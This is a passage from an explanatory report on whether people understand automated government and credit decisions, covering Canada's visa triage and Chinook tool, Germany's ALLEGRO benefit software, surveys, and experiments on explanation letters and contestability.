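Advice from strangers probably works best for people with ordinary cases, because people with unusual cases will find fewer similar ones to compare with their own. Das and colleagues also worry that applicants who guess at what officers want may slightly misrepresent their cases to match. Officers would then have more to verify, and later applicants would wait longer.

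### Refusals that people wrote

Human officers issued all the visitor-visa refusals that puzzled these applicants, so the study gives no direct evidence that the decision tree made refusals harder to understand. It compares an assessment of a sorting system with complaints about refusals and delays, and IRCC could fairly reply that "little to no impact" described the sorting, not the loss of a visa. The posters rarely mentioned algorithms. We also don't know how well people understood refusals before 2018, or how the many applicants who never post on Reddit understand theirs. Das and colleagues present the posts as individual accounts, not as a sample of public opinion.

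Software is more plausibly to blame for some of the uncertainty about waiting. It speeds up routine applications, but an applicant whose file is not routine has no obvious way to know that it went into a slower group.

The sorting might also influence officers. According to the impact assessment, they see neither the rules nor the model's analysis. But an officer who receives a file for a full eligibility check can often infer that the model did not approve it, though not with certainty, because the occasional file is a sample. IRCC seems to expect officers to notice, because it teaches them that the lack of an automatic approval does not mean they should refuse. No published evidence shows how well this training works.

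In 2023, IRCC launched a separate tool that uses machine learning to find patterns in cases where officers have confirmed that someone misused the system, for example with forged documents. The department uses these patterns to select new applications for further verification. It says that the results do not go directly to the officers who decide. The immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed told New Canadian Media that in thousands of refusal files she had seen risk indicators mentioned only a handful of times. She believes that officers who know a file is high-risk are more likely to look for reasons to refuse it, which is a form of the automation bias that Citron described in Colorado. She also pointed to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary application. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, said that the records applicants can obtain contain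 no simple note of whether automated sorting played a part, and that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system classified them.

So these applicants usually don't know whether software took part in the decision, which is the second of the five things. Ansari's clients could read all the department's published assessments and still not know what had happened to their own files.

### The Chinook spreadsheet

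Much of the public argument has been about a different program, Chinook, a tool based on Microsoft Excel that gathers information from the department's slow case-management system into a single view. Officers have used it since 2018. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) reports that a sample study in December 2020 found that Chinook made processing 18 to 30% more efficient. The department insists that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions.

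The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* reports that some lawyers became suspicious because more clients, especially those from certain countries, were arriving with form refusals that seemed unrelated to their cases. They worried that officers were reading a condensed summary and choosing a standard sentence. A spreadsheet without AI could have this effect, so the department's denial that Chinook uses AI does not really address their concern.

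Officers can also enter "indicators" and keywords in Chinook to warn colleagues about a trend or a particular concern, or to mark an application for faster handling, for instance when the traveller is going to a wedding. IRCC withholds keywords linked to investigations on the grounds that publishing them could encourage fraud, much as the Dutch government argued about SyRI. But IRCC states that if an indicator applies to an application, it appears in the notes on that person's file. An applicant who obtains the full notes can therefore see any indicators that applied to her own case.

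IRCC expected to finish an impact assessment of Chinook, its spreadsheet for consolidating applications, in autumn 2023. The assessment is still marked "in progress" in the department's *Uses of technology across the department*.

In *Haghshenas*, a man argued that an officer had used AI, through Chinook, to help refuse his work permit, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. The Federal Court held that the use of Chinook was irrelevant and that what mattered was whether the decision was reasonable. That is sensible for a single refusal, but less satisfactory if the complaint is that thousands of people were refused in the same words, because a judge who reviews one file cannot see the others.

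### Whether refusals now come with reasons

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has included officers' notes with most refusals of temporary applications, including visitor and transit visas, since 29 July 2025, and with most refusals of permanent residence since 26 May 2026, according to its *Explaining application refusals*. Before that, the department instructed officers to record detailed reasons in the notes, according to IRCC's *Temporary residents*, but applicants normally saw only a form letter and had to request the notes separately. The department may still remove sensitive passages from the notes. It doesn't send them with some types of refusal, including those for electronic travel authorisations and humanitarian applications.

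Das and colleagues collected their posts on 23 September 2025, only eight weeks after the change, so nearly all of the posts were written when most applicants did not automatically receive the officer's reasons.

Two people who work with applicants criticised the first notes. In The PIE News' *Canada* (2025), Philipp Reichert of the University of British Columbia called them "disappointingly brief and surface-level". The lawyer Will Tao said they repeated the old boilerplate but left out information about Chinook, how applications were sorted and when each step took place, which would make it hard to discover that an officer had decided many cases in bulk. Both spoke two days into the new policy, so their comments are weak evidence about the notes people receive now. In 2026, though, Cassandra Fultz of DF Immigration told New Canadian Media that she routinely saw refusals stating only that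 the purpose of travel "is not consistent with a temporary stay", with no discussion of the evidence.

A useful note to the transit passenger might have read, "You showed C$1,500 but no ticket out of Canada." He would then have known to send a ticket next time, or that the officer had overlooked one he had already sent.

IRCC treats the notes as incomplete. It tells people who ask the Federal Court to review a refusal to say that they have not received the reasons, even if they have received a note. This allows the court to request the full reasons and check whether anyone removed part of them. Someone without a lawyer could easily find this instruction confusing.

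More detail would not necessarily mean more accuracy. The department does not allow officers to use generative AI when deciding applications. But according to New Canadian Media, the Toronto Star reported in March 2026 that a woman had been refused permanent residence after a review assisted by generative AI included invented details of her job duties. She could recognise the mistake because it was about her own work.

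### German claimants and their caseworkers

Visa applicants rarely meet the officer who decides, but people who claim benefits in Germany can usually talk to someone. *Surveillance, Discretion and Governance in Automated Welfare*, by Well, Currie and Stewart, examines ALLEGRO, the software that has calculated the basic unemployment benefit there since 2014. They read 30 legal and administrative documents and about a dozen newspaper reports, and in 2019 interviewed two specialists from the federal employment agency, a business consultant, an employee of a local jobcentre and two claimants.

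ALLEGRO is rule-based automation. A caseworker enters the claimant's income, savings, housing and household, and the program calculates the benefit. The caseworker, and sometimes a colleague, checks the result. Another program then compiles a notice of up to 50 pages and sends it to the claimant.

The difficult judgments come before the calculation. For example, if a claimant lives with a partner, the partner's income reduces the benefit, and the claimant must prove what kind of relationship they have. If a caseworker wrongly decided that two flatmates were a couple, ALLEGRO would deduct the flatmate's income and do every sum correctly. The claimant could check 50 pages of arithmetic without finding an error, because the mistake she needs to dispute is one entry the caseworker made.

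The two claimants complained mainly about people. They said that documents had gone missing, and that staff had pressed them not to apply for help they were entitled to and had asked for sensitive health information. Agency employees confirmed that jobcentres do not actively tell applicants what they can claim. An applicant may therefore understand the notice about the benefit she receives but never hear about another she could have claimed.

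Data sharing might be harder for claimants to notice. When customs officers suspect someone of working off the books, they can call the agency to ask whether the person receives benefits. If so, the jobcentre starts calling the person in for interviews at short notice, to interrupt the suspected job. The consultant said people gave up their benefit after being called in two or three times. It seems unlikely that the jobcentre tells them why the interviews began.

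Well and colleagues describe their work as exploratory, and two claimants cannot represent the millions of people on the benefit. They also did not test whether either claimant could follow a notice. But their study does describe a case of extensive automation in which claimants could still discuss their files with a person. They contrast this with Indiana, where the political scientist Virginia Eubanks found that an automated welfare system left people who had trouble enrolling with a telephone hotline instead of a caseworker they could visit, and that enrolment fell sharply. If the German claimants were still confused, access to a caseworker is not enough when the caseworker does not volunteer information.

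### Where software has made things clearer

There is some evidence of improvement, but most of it concerns applicants' progress through the system, not the reasons for decisions. By the end of September 2025, more than 91,000 people had used IRCC's new online account to apply for a visitor visa. Users said they were more satisfied with how clearly they were informed about their application's status, according to an IRCC briefing (2025). In October 2025, IRCC also improved its online tool for processing times, which now estimates how many people are ahead of an applicant. The Reddit users were trying to work out something similar by comparing their own waits.

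Neither improvement helps a refused applicant learn what went wrong. The Danish decision letters and SCHUFA's new credit score are still better examples of how to explain a refusal.

In the department's annual client survey, cited in the same briefing, 88% of visitor-visa clients and 72% of study-permit clients were satisfied with the service in 2025. The visitor-visa figure is surprisingly high, given the 54% refusal rate of the previous year. If the survey had covered refused applicants in that proportion, at least 42 of every 100 respondents would have been both refused and satisfied. It seems more likely that most respondents had received their visas. Even if the survey had reached everyone, satisfaction would not show that applicants understood the decisions, because they could be happy with a visa without knowing that a model had helped to approve it.

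### What population surveys ask

Surveys of the general public mix up awareness, attitudes and understanding. Joan's rent claim, for example, failed because of £200 in back pay. A researcher could test her awareness by asking whether she knows that software took part in the refusal, or her attitude by asking whether she thinks software should decide such claims. But the researcher would test her understanding of the decision only by giving her the letter and the four payslips and asking her to find what pushed the average over £400. She might answer that correctly at once even if she didn't know software was involved and strongly opposed its use.

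*Automation scenarios* (Kaun, Larsson and Masso, 2024) reports one of the larger surveys of attitudes. The market research company Kantar Sifo questioned 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden, aged 18 to 75, in October and November 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The samples were meant to represent each population, but only 15 to 17% of those invited took part, which is normal for online panels.

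Respondents read three short invented cases. In the first, an employment service gives job seekers a 20-item questionnaire and uses their scores to sort them into groups that receive different training and support. In the second, social services calculate the risk that a child will come to harm at home from facts such as the parents' drug use, income and neighbourhood, and a high score automatically leads to a visit. In the third, police use facial recognition to stop and search people who match a database, although the system produces many false matches.

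After each case, people rated three statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 4 ("completely agree"). For the employment service, the statements were about whether the system would be efficient, objective and just. The researchers averaged the ratings so that a higher number meant a more favourable view.

| Average rating, from 1 to 4 | Estonia | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting job seekers | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.35 |
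| Scoring the risk of harm to children | 2.85 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Facial recognition by police | 2.83 | 2.71 | 2.67 |

The midpoint is 2.5, so opinion was slightly against the first system and slightly in favour of the other two. The differences between countries were small. Those between systems look larger, but the statements differed from case to case, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

Survey respondents also rated themselves "not aware", "somewhat aware" or "very aware" of each of three statements about their rights when automated systems use their data. Nobody checked whether they could say what the rights were. Those who reported more awareness were less favourable to the child welfare system in Germany and Estonia and to the police system in Sweden. For the employment service, awareness made no significant difference. In discussing the child welfare result, Kaun and colleagues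 describe the more aware respondents as more "concerned" about their rights, but the question was about awareness, and a person can have either without the other.

In the survey, people who trusted public institutions more were generally less favourable to the automated systems. This may be because they trust the officials who make these decisions now and see no need to replace them, though the survey had no question about their reasons.

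The invented cases are a sensible way to get informed opinions about an unfamiliar subject. But they told respondents plainly what each system does, and one also warned of the system's errors. People affected by real systems seldom get such a description, so the results don't show what those people know. Kaun and colleagues cite a study by Denk, Hedström and Karlsson (2022) that found only a minority of citizens are aware of automated decisions in the public sector. They also cite Dutch research by Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese (2020), in which most participants thought automated decisions fairer than human ones. Together, these findings suggest that many people have opinions about automated decisions without knowing where authorities use them.

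None of these surveys asked people to explain a real decision and then checked their explanations against the file. Das and colleagues did not do this with the Reddit posts, and Well and colleagues did not do it in their interviews.

### Before and after

No one seems to have published a survey that used the same questions with the people affected before and after an authority automated a decision. The closest evidence comes from professionals, such as the lawyers who remember refusal letters becoming vaguer after officers got Chinook. They may be right, but they mostly see clients with a problem, and they cannot tell from memory whether the change came from Chinook or from the triage models that started in the same year.

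Canada offered a good opportunity for such a study because Chinese and Indian applicants had gone through automated triage since 2018, while applicants from all other countries joined them in January 2022. Researchers could have asked refused applicants from both groups what the letter meant and what they would change, in 2021 and again in 2023. If understanding had fallen only among applicants from the other countries, the triage would have been a plausible cause. The comparison would have been imperfect, because the department updated the models for Chinese and Indian applicants at the same time, but much better than anything available now.

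A similar comparison is still possible for the officers' notes. Temporary applicants began to receive them in July 2025, and permanent applicants in May 2026. Because Reddit posts are dated, a researcher could count how often people in each group asked there why they had been refused, and compare the periods before, between and after those dates. If the questions fell first among temporary applicants, that would suggest the notes had answered some of them, though people who misread the notes and felt sure they understood would also stop asking.

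## Experiments on whether explanations help

Researchers can't easily tell from a survey or interview whether someone understood a decision, because they rarely know whether the decision was right. In an experiment, they can write the decision letter themselves, include a mistake and count how many readers notice it. They can also assign letters at random, so that any difference in what readers notice comes from the letters rather than from who received them. A large British experiment of this kind found that people who got more explanation of a credit decision were often worse at noticing that it was wrong.

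### Five credit applications and four letters

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, reports an experiment with 8,860 UK adults. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each of five rounds, participants imagined that they had applied for a credit card and saw a profile of themselves, which they had to treat as true, and a letter with the lender's decision. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for every correct answer.

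All the letters explained that software had helped officers find risky applications but did not decide alone. Apart from that, each participant received one of four kinds of letter, chosen at random:

- The *data letter* listed six facts that the software could have used, such as income and recent debt-collection accounts. It gave the source of each fact and the average for past applicants, and added that the software did not always consider all of them.
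- The *factors letter* listed only the facts that the software had used for this applicant, with the importance of each and whether it had helped or hurt the application.
- The *combined letter* listed the same facts as the factors letter and added the averages and sources.
- The *rule letter* was the combined letter plus the exact rule that had produced the result.

The software was a simple decision tree the researchers had built from real credit files to predict whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. It was right in two of the five cases, an acceptance and a refusal. The other three were refusals with a planted error.

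In the *wrong data* case, the letter showed one debt-collection account and the profile showed none, so anyone who compared the two could find the mistake. In the *single fact* case, the software refused someone who earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of their credit limit, only because of one debt-collection account. In the *ignored income* case, it refused someone who earned £280,000 without considering their income at all. The last two letters did not contradict the profile, so to challenge those decisions, participants had to think that the software's reasoning was bad.

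### What people noticed

The table gives the results for the data letter and shows how far the other letters raised or lowered them, in percentage points.

| | Data letter | Factors letter | Combined letter | Rule letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the reliance on a single fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
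| Challenged the ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Knew which change would help most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

More than 90% of people in every group recognized that the two correct decisions were correct, and the letters made a difference only when the decision was wrong.

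The rule letter, which comes closest to what the EU's top court wants credit bureaus to explain, had the worst results. But the rule did not cause all of the difference, because this letter also listed fewer facts than the data letter and told people how each one had affected the result. The combined letter is a fairer comparison because it was identical except that it left out the rule. Adding the rule lowered the overall score by about 4 points, with drops of 12 points in the single-fact case, 5 in the ignored-income case and 2 in the wrong-data case.

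Most of the 20-point drop in the ignored-income case therefore came from the other differences between the data letter and the rule letter, though the experiment cannot separate their effects. The shorter list of facts probably played a part. The data letter showed an income of £280,000 beside an average of £43,166 and included a warning that the software might not have considered everything, which comes close to pointing out the mistake. The other letters left income out, although it was still in the profile.

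The lender also warned applicants that it would reconsider a decision only if they gave a valid reason. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports how many of the people who rightly challenged a decision picked the right reason from a list. In the ignored-income case, 61% of challengers with the data letter did so, compared with 44% of those with the rule letter. Combined with the share of people who challenged at all, these figures mean that about 31% of people with the data letter both objected and picked the right reason, compared with about 14% with the rule letter. When the data was wrong, the factors letter did better. About 76% of people with that letter correctly identified the error, compared with about 64% with the data letter.

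The refusal in the ignored-income case may not have been a mistake. The applicant had a high income, but had recently paid late, had paid off only 2% of their credit and was using 80% of their limit. The researchers classed the refusal as wrong because it did not match their own prediction of whether the applicant would miss a payment. A careful reader could have agreed with the lender, so some of the people who did not object may have understood the letter. But this does not explain the differences between the groups, since everyone judged the same case.

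### Why more explanation might hurt

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that a simple error is easier to see when there is less to read. In the wrong-data case, the factors letter had one row, which contained the false debt-collection account, while the data letter had six. The researchers cite Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that more information made a model's mistakes harder to detect. Belton and colleagues add that the factors letter's advantage could reverse if the software used many facts, because that letter would then be long too.

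The second hypothesis is that explaining the software's reasoning encourages people to check whether the lender followed that reasoning instead of asking whether it was sound. If Joan's letter sets out the sum very clearly, she could easily check the arithmetic, find it correct and never think to argue that her back pay belonged to the spring. Idaho's budget notices had a similar weakness.

The 12-point drop in the single-fact case is good evidence for the second hypothesis, because only the rule differed between the two letters. But the experiment was not designed to test why the letters had different effects, and the rule's wording may also have mattered. As written, the lender would reject applicants whose number of debt-collection accounts was "greater than 0.5". That is how a decision tree expresses "one or more", but it is unnatural in a letter. More people might have objected if the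 letter had read, "We refuse anyone with a debt-collection account in the last two years, whatever they earn."

The wording may also explain why people with the rule letter did worse on a question about how the lender made its decisions. The correct answer was that the software compares applicants with similar people and flags risky applicants for a person to review. Only 46% of people with the data letter got this right, and the share was 12 percentage points lower with the rule letter. The rule ended with the words "Reject the application", so a reader could reasonably have concluded that the software rejected people by itself.

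Every group received an explanation, because the researchers thought it would not be very informative to ask people to judge a decision without knowing anything about how the lender had made it. The experiment can therefore rank the four letters but cannot show whether any of them is better than a bare refusal. An explanation must have helped in the wrong-data case, because nobody could have known that the lender had the wrong figure without the letter's table. It is less clear whether explanations helped with the other two errors. Someone who saw only a profile with an income of £180,000 and the word "Rejected" might have been more inclined to object than someone who had also read the rule.

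### Feeling informed

People with the rule letter were worse at finding the errors than those with the data letter, but more of them felt confident about disagreeing with a decision (76% compared with 72%). This gap between confidence and accuracy is the result with the most obvious implications for how authorities test their letters.

The wording of the question makes the gap a little less striking. According to the FCA's annex, participants were asked how confident they would feel about disagreeing with an algorithm-assisted decision "if you thought it was wrong". A person can be confident about challenging a decision she thinks is wrong and still fail to notice errors. So people with the rule letter did not necessarily overrate their ability to find mistakes.

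Of the participants who received the rule letter, 78% thought they had enough information about how the lender made the decision, compared with 62% of those who received the data letter. An authority that tried out both letters and asked recipients which was more satisfactory would probably choose the rule letter. If real claimants behaved like the participants, more of the authority's wrongful refusals would then go unchallenged.

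### Reasons and the feeling of fairness

Most experiments on explanations for official decisions measure whether people think the decision is fair or legitimate. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, measured this in 4,250 people selected to match the German population aged 18 to 69 by age, gender and education. Each participant read about three refused requests: an Afghan asylum seeker's request to move to a reception centre in Hamburg, where his sister lived; a mother's request for a place at a bilingual nursery within walking distance; and a business psychology graduate's application to a master's programme in psychology.

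Half the participants saw letters signed by an official called Meyer. The other half saw the same letters unsigned, with a statement that the decision was completely automatic. This comes close to comparing a person and a program that refuse the same claim for the same reasons, which most of the evidence on automation does not do.

The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. In the nursery case, the shortest letter contained only the refusal. A second added that the authority allocated places under "the applicable regulations". The researchers call this reason a placebo because it gives the applicant no information. A third gave the general rule that places depend on the capacity of the nurseries a parent selects. The two most detailed letters gave this rule and applied it to the mother. One said that the nurseries she had chosen were full, and the other said that she could have had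 an offer if she had considered nurseries further away.

Participants rated the fairness of the outcome and of the applicant's treatment from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the two.

| Reasons in the letter | Rise in fairness, official | Rise in fairness, software | Remaining gap in favour of the official |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.56 |
| "Applicable regulations" | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
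| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Rule, and what would have changed the outcome | 0.74 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| Rule, and why this person failed | 0.82 | 1.22 | 0.17 |

People thought a refusal was less fair when they believed software had made it, even when the letters were otherwise identical. Giving reasons specific to the individual removed most of this difference. It almost disappeared in the university case, but about 0.3 points remained in the nursery case. Even the most detailed letters scored only about 4, the middle of the scale, though that is reasonable for a refusal.

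The placebo result is a reason for caution about using fairness ratings to judge explanations. A sentence with no information raised the rating by 0.3 to 0.4 points. When an official signed the university letters, people rated the placebo about as fair as the letters with individual reasons. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the length of the admission rule may have put people off the fuller letters, though they could not test this.

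In one version of the asylum seeker's letter, the authority told him that it would have granted his request if his wife or child had lived in Hamburg instead of his sister. Participants thought this explanation at least as fair as the plain one, but he cannot act on it. Nor would it help him much in disputing the decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that counterfactual explanations are generally of limited value for that purpose.

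None of the three refusals contained a planted error, so the study did not test whether the reasons would have helped anyone catch one. The researchers also asked how comprehensible each decision was, but they analyse only the fairness ratings and note that the two sets of ratings were closely related. This could be because people find a decision fairer once they understand it, or because they call a decision comprehensible when they find it acceptable.

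*Algorithmic governance* (2025) describes similar Finnish experiments on automated child protection decisions, with 3,245 citizens and 842 senior public administrators. Both groups considered the decisions more legitimate when the algorithm was transparent and when humans kept some discretion. Both effects were larger among the administrators. If that holds for explanation letters too, officials who approve a letter because it reassures them may overestimate how much it will reassure the public.

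### Thirty people and a job-seeker score

Two small Austrian studies looked more closely at how people come to understand a system. Both were based on a program that the country's public employment service had planned but never put into regular use. It would have used logistic regression, the method behind Joan's risk score, to estimate job-seekers' chances of finding work based on facts such as age, gender, education and citizenship. Advisers would have used the result to decide how much support to give each person.

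In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) explained this system to 30 people with a flowchart about an invented job-seeker called Hannah. Ten read notes on the chart, ten had a researcher talk them through it, and ten used an interactive version. All 30 then had to estimate other job-seekers' chances and explain in their own words how the program would treat a new case, without looking back at the chart.

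The people with written notes had the most difficulty. A car mechanic said he found it easier when someone explained things to him, because he could keep asking until he understood. Of the 20 people who had the conversation or the interactive version, only one would have preferred text. Forgetting was common in all three groups, especially among people with less education.

This was a qualitative study, and ten people per group are too few to estimate the size of such a difference. The groups were also not closely matched. But nearly all legally required explanations, and all those in the British and German experiments, are written. If conversation works better for people who find text difficult, Robodebt's planners removed the more useful explanation by leaving the phone number off the letter.

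*Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 24 people, including job-seekers, advisers, retired people and care workers. They had half an hour to question a researcher about either the job-seeker score or a wristband that detects falls, then voted on whether to introduce it. Before and after, they rated their understanding of the system and their confidence in their vote on five-point scales. Nine people became more confident, but only four rated their understanding higher afterwards, and six rated it lower.

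A fall in self-rated understanding may be a sign of progress. One job-seeker told the researcher, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." An 80-year-old who rated their own understanding highly explained that there was a lot about artificial intelligence on television at night. An authority that surveyed these two people would have counted only the television viewer as a success.

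Some participants also tried to rely on someone else's judgment. The same job-seeker wanted to know whether the researcher would have voted yes. Asking another person is a sensible way to deal with a complicated subject if that person is independent and well informed. A claimant has less reason to rely on the answer if she asks the authority that refused her.

### Fairness, recall and finding a mistake

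These experiments measure at least three different things that people often call "understanding": whether recipients feel fairly treated, whether they can recall how the system works (for example, which facts it uses), and whether they can tell that a particular decision is wrong.

An explanation can improve one of these and make another worse. In the British experiment, people with the factors letter were 18 points better at picking the change most likely to get the application accepted, which was to have fewer debt-collection accounts. This is unsurprising, because the data letter did not show which facts mattered most. But the same people were 11 points worse at objecting when the software ignored a very high income. We could reasonably say Joan understood her refusal if she could say what would have changed the outcome and could notice a mistake. The experiment suggests that a letter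 can make people better at the first of these and worse at the second.

Which result matters most depends on the claimant's situation. A claimant who was correctly refused mainly needs to know what would change the decision, while one who was wrongly refused needs to notice the error, and a letter that leaves her feeling well treated may discourage her from looking for it. The authority benefits in both cases when claimants feel fairly treated, because people who accept a refusal do not appeal. Fairness still matters, but this is a reason to be suspicious when an authority offers satisfaction scores as proof that its letters are clear.

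The British results do not imply that lenders should keep their rules secret. An outsider who knows the rule in the single-fact case can see that it would refuse every high earner with one debt-collection account, which a list of facts would not show. Also, no participant received a letter that gave both the rule and the relevant facts the software had ignored. Such a letter might have combined the advantages of both, especially if it also invited people to object to the rule itself.

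### An invented refusal and a real one

The participants had several advantages over real claimants. They knew that the software could make errors, and three of the four refusals they saw were wrong. They earned money for correctly accepting or challenging each decision. In the wrong-data case, they could see the correct figure. Robodebt recipients, by contrast, often had to find old payslips, and some never received their letters.

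Participants could also challenge a decision with just a click. A real challenge takes time and evidence, and it can feel risky, as reapplying did to the pregnant woman whose parents Canada had refused. When Australia's benefits department told Robodebt recipients that they could ask for a review, fewer than 1% did. That figure can't be compared directly with the 31% to 95% who challenged errors in the British experiment, because nobody knows how many of the Australians had noticed a mistake. But it suggests that the experiment is a poor guide to how often people challenge real decisions.

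Fear could make people read a decision more carefully or less. Someone about to lose her rent money might read a letter more closely than a person earning a small fee for judging a stranger's credit application. She also knows her own life, so she might quickly notice a false debt or a wrong date. Or she might read the word "refused", panic and put the letter in a drawer. These experiments don't show which is more common. Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) discussed invented decisions with 60 people in four countries for *A cold, technical decision-maker*, and warned that participants might have reacted differently to situations they knew from everyday life.

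Paid online panels create a further problem, because their members are used to reading instructions on a screen and answering questions about them. Henning and Langenbach matched their sample to the population by age, gender and education, but they excluded anyone who failed a check such as naming the city where the asylum seeker's sister lived. Researchers have good reasons for such checks, but an authority has to write to the people who would have failed them. Survey panels probably include very few people like the Idaho participants who could not read their budget notices.

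Because the conditions were artificial, the percentages are weak evidence of how many real claimants would spot an error. The differences between letters are more informative because every group worked under the same conditions, but they might change with a different kind of decision or a better-written rule.

An authority should not plant errors in real decisions, but it could learn more from its own claimants by randomly sending each refused claimant one of two versions of its refusal letter. Officials could then thoroughly re-examine a sample of the cases, whether or not anyone had complained, to find out which refusals were wrong. The authority could compare how many of the wrongly refused claimants who received each version had challenged the decision.

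## Research on contesting decisions, and the record of appeals

When an authority wrongly refuses someone, she needs the decision changed, and an explanation is useful to her mainly if it helps with that. Many researchers therefore treat the power to correct a decision as the goal and explanation as one means to it. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, imagines a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She has an explanation, but she can't check the number, see how different facts would change it or produce evidence against it.

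Stewart lists five ways in which a challenge can fail. The person may get no reasons, or reasons she cannot check. She may have evidence but nowhere to submit it. The reviewer may follow no published standard, like the Idaho manager who decided for herself what "health and safety" required. Or the person may win and see nothing change, as when a credit bureau admits an error but leaves it on file. Most explanation laws deal only with the lack of reasons.

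Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. People who had obtained some evidence about the system won 101 of their 109 finished cases, or 93%, while those with none won one of 11. The gap is less impressive than it looks, partly because of how the cases were classified. One researcher classified them all, and counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so strong cases were more likely to end up in the group with evidence. Stewart accepts that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, and does not claim that access to evidence causes people to win.

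### A true explanation that hides two mistakes

Maya, an invented borrower, applies for a loan. The lender's model gives her one point for every £10 of monthly income and 100 points for her payment record. It takes off 25 points because she is a woman, which is unlawful. She needs 300 points. The lender has her income as £2,050 a month, but since her last pay rise she has earned £2,350.

| | Maya's file | With her real income | If she were a man |
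|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 205 | 235 | 205 |
| Payment record | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sex | −25 | −25 | 0 |
| Total (300 needed) | 280 | 310 | 305 |

The lender refuses her and explains that it would have approved the loan if her income had been £200 a month higher. This is true, because the extra £200 would have earned her the missing 20 points. But the lender would also have approved her if it had known her real income, or if she had been a man, and it doesn't tell her either of these things.

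The £200 figure is meant as *recourse*. Maya could take on extra shifts and apply again. This advice assumes that the refusal was right, whereas *contestability* starts from the possibility that it was wrong. If the lender has understated her income, Maya could waste months working longer hours to reach an income she already has. Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König base their definitions on this contrast between recourse and contestability in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*.

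Mistakes like the one in Maya's file are common. Sweden's social insurance agency makes about nine million decisions a year on the income it uses to calculate sickness and parental benefits. According to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Out-of-date income details in SGI decisions* (2026), old information leads to benefits that are too low in around 40,000 cases a year. The people affected may have even less reason than Maya to suspect a mistake, because they get a payment.

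### What can overturn a decision

A lender wants to know whether Maya will repay, which nobody can observe in advance. It therefore estimates how likely she is to repay and approves the loan if the probability is above a threshold, *τ*. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish the decision the lender actually makes from two better ones:

- With perfect foresight, it would approve her if she was in fact going to repay.
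- With a perfect model and correct records, it would approve her if *p*(*x*) > *τ*, where *x* is the true value of the facts it considers and *p*(*x*) is the true probability that someone with those facts repays.
- In practice, it approves her if *q*(*r*) > *τ*, where *r* is what its records contain and *q* is its model's estimate.

The lender can therefore make a mistake because its model is inaccurate, its records are wrong, or it considers too few facts. Freiesleben and colleagues propose a kind of evidence for each problem.

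The evidence about the model comes from disagreement between equally good alternatives. Developers make some choices arbitrarily, such as which random numbers to use in training, and different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but give different decisions for the same person. Suppose the lender trained 100 models this way, and 70 refused Maya while 30 approved her. Either the 70 are wrong because she should get the loan, or the 30 are wrong because she should not, so at least 30% of the models get her case wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues think the lender should tell her about the disagreement.

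This is a good reason for a person to review her case, but it seems to be weaker evidence that the refusal was wrong. The 30% describes the whole set of models, and if refusal is the right answer, the model that refused her is among the 70% that were correct. This kind of evidence also can't help someone like Joan, who was refused under a written rule.

An error in the records is a stronger ground for contesting a decision. If Maya proves that she earns £2,350, and the lender's model approves her at that income, the lender would have to doubt its own model to keep refusing her. To make this argument, she needs to see the income on file and find out what result the model gives with the correct figure. Freiesleben and colleagues call the second of these "what-if" access.

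Maya may also have evidence that was never entered into the model, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The lender should be willing to consider it, just as a professor who suspects a student of cheating would look at her earlier drafts if she produced them. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who makes the best possible use of additional facts will, on average, make no more wrong decisions than before. In practice the lender has no model that includes Maya's contract, so someone has to judge how much it matters, and Maya may end up negotiating with the lender.

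Counterfactual explanations alone provide none of this evidence. Suppose a borrower learns that an extra £5 a month would have got her the loan. She might reasonably think that two applicants who differ by only £5 a month should get the same decision. Even if she is right, the model's mistake may have been to approve the applicant with the extra £5, not to refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues show that two other popular techniques have the same weakness. At best, they reveal that the model made an error in the person's case or a similar one.

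They also argue that the GDPR may already give people a right to the stronger evidence, because people cannot use their right to contest a solely automated decision without that evidence. The EU's top court has not interpreted the GDPR that broadly.

### When a counterfactual is enough

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside, so their framework does not cover the 25 points that Maya lost for being a woman. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) argue that a counterfactual such as "if you had been a man, we would have approved the loan" gives her grounds to demand a review, even if some smaller change would also have altered the result.

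Much of the difference between the two papers comes from the questions they ask. Huang and Grote ask only whether the evidence shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should make the lender reverse its decision.

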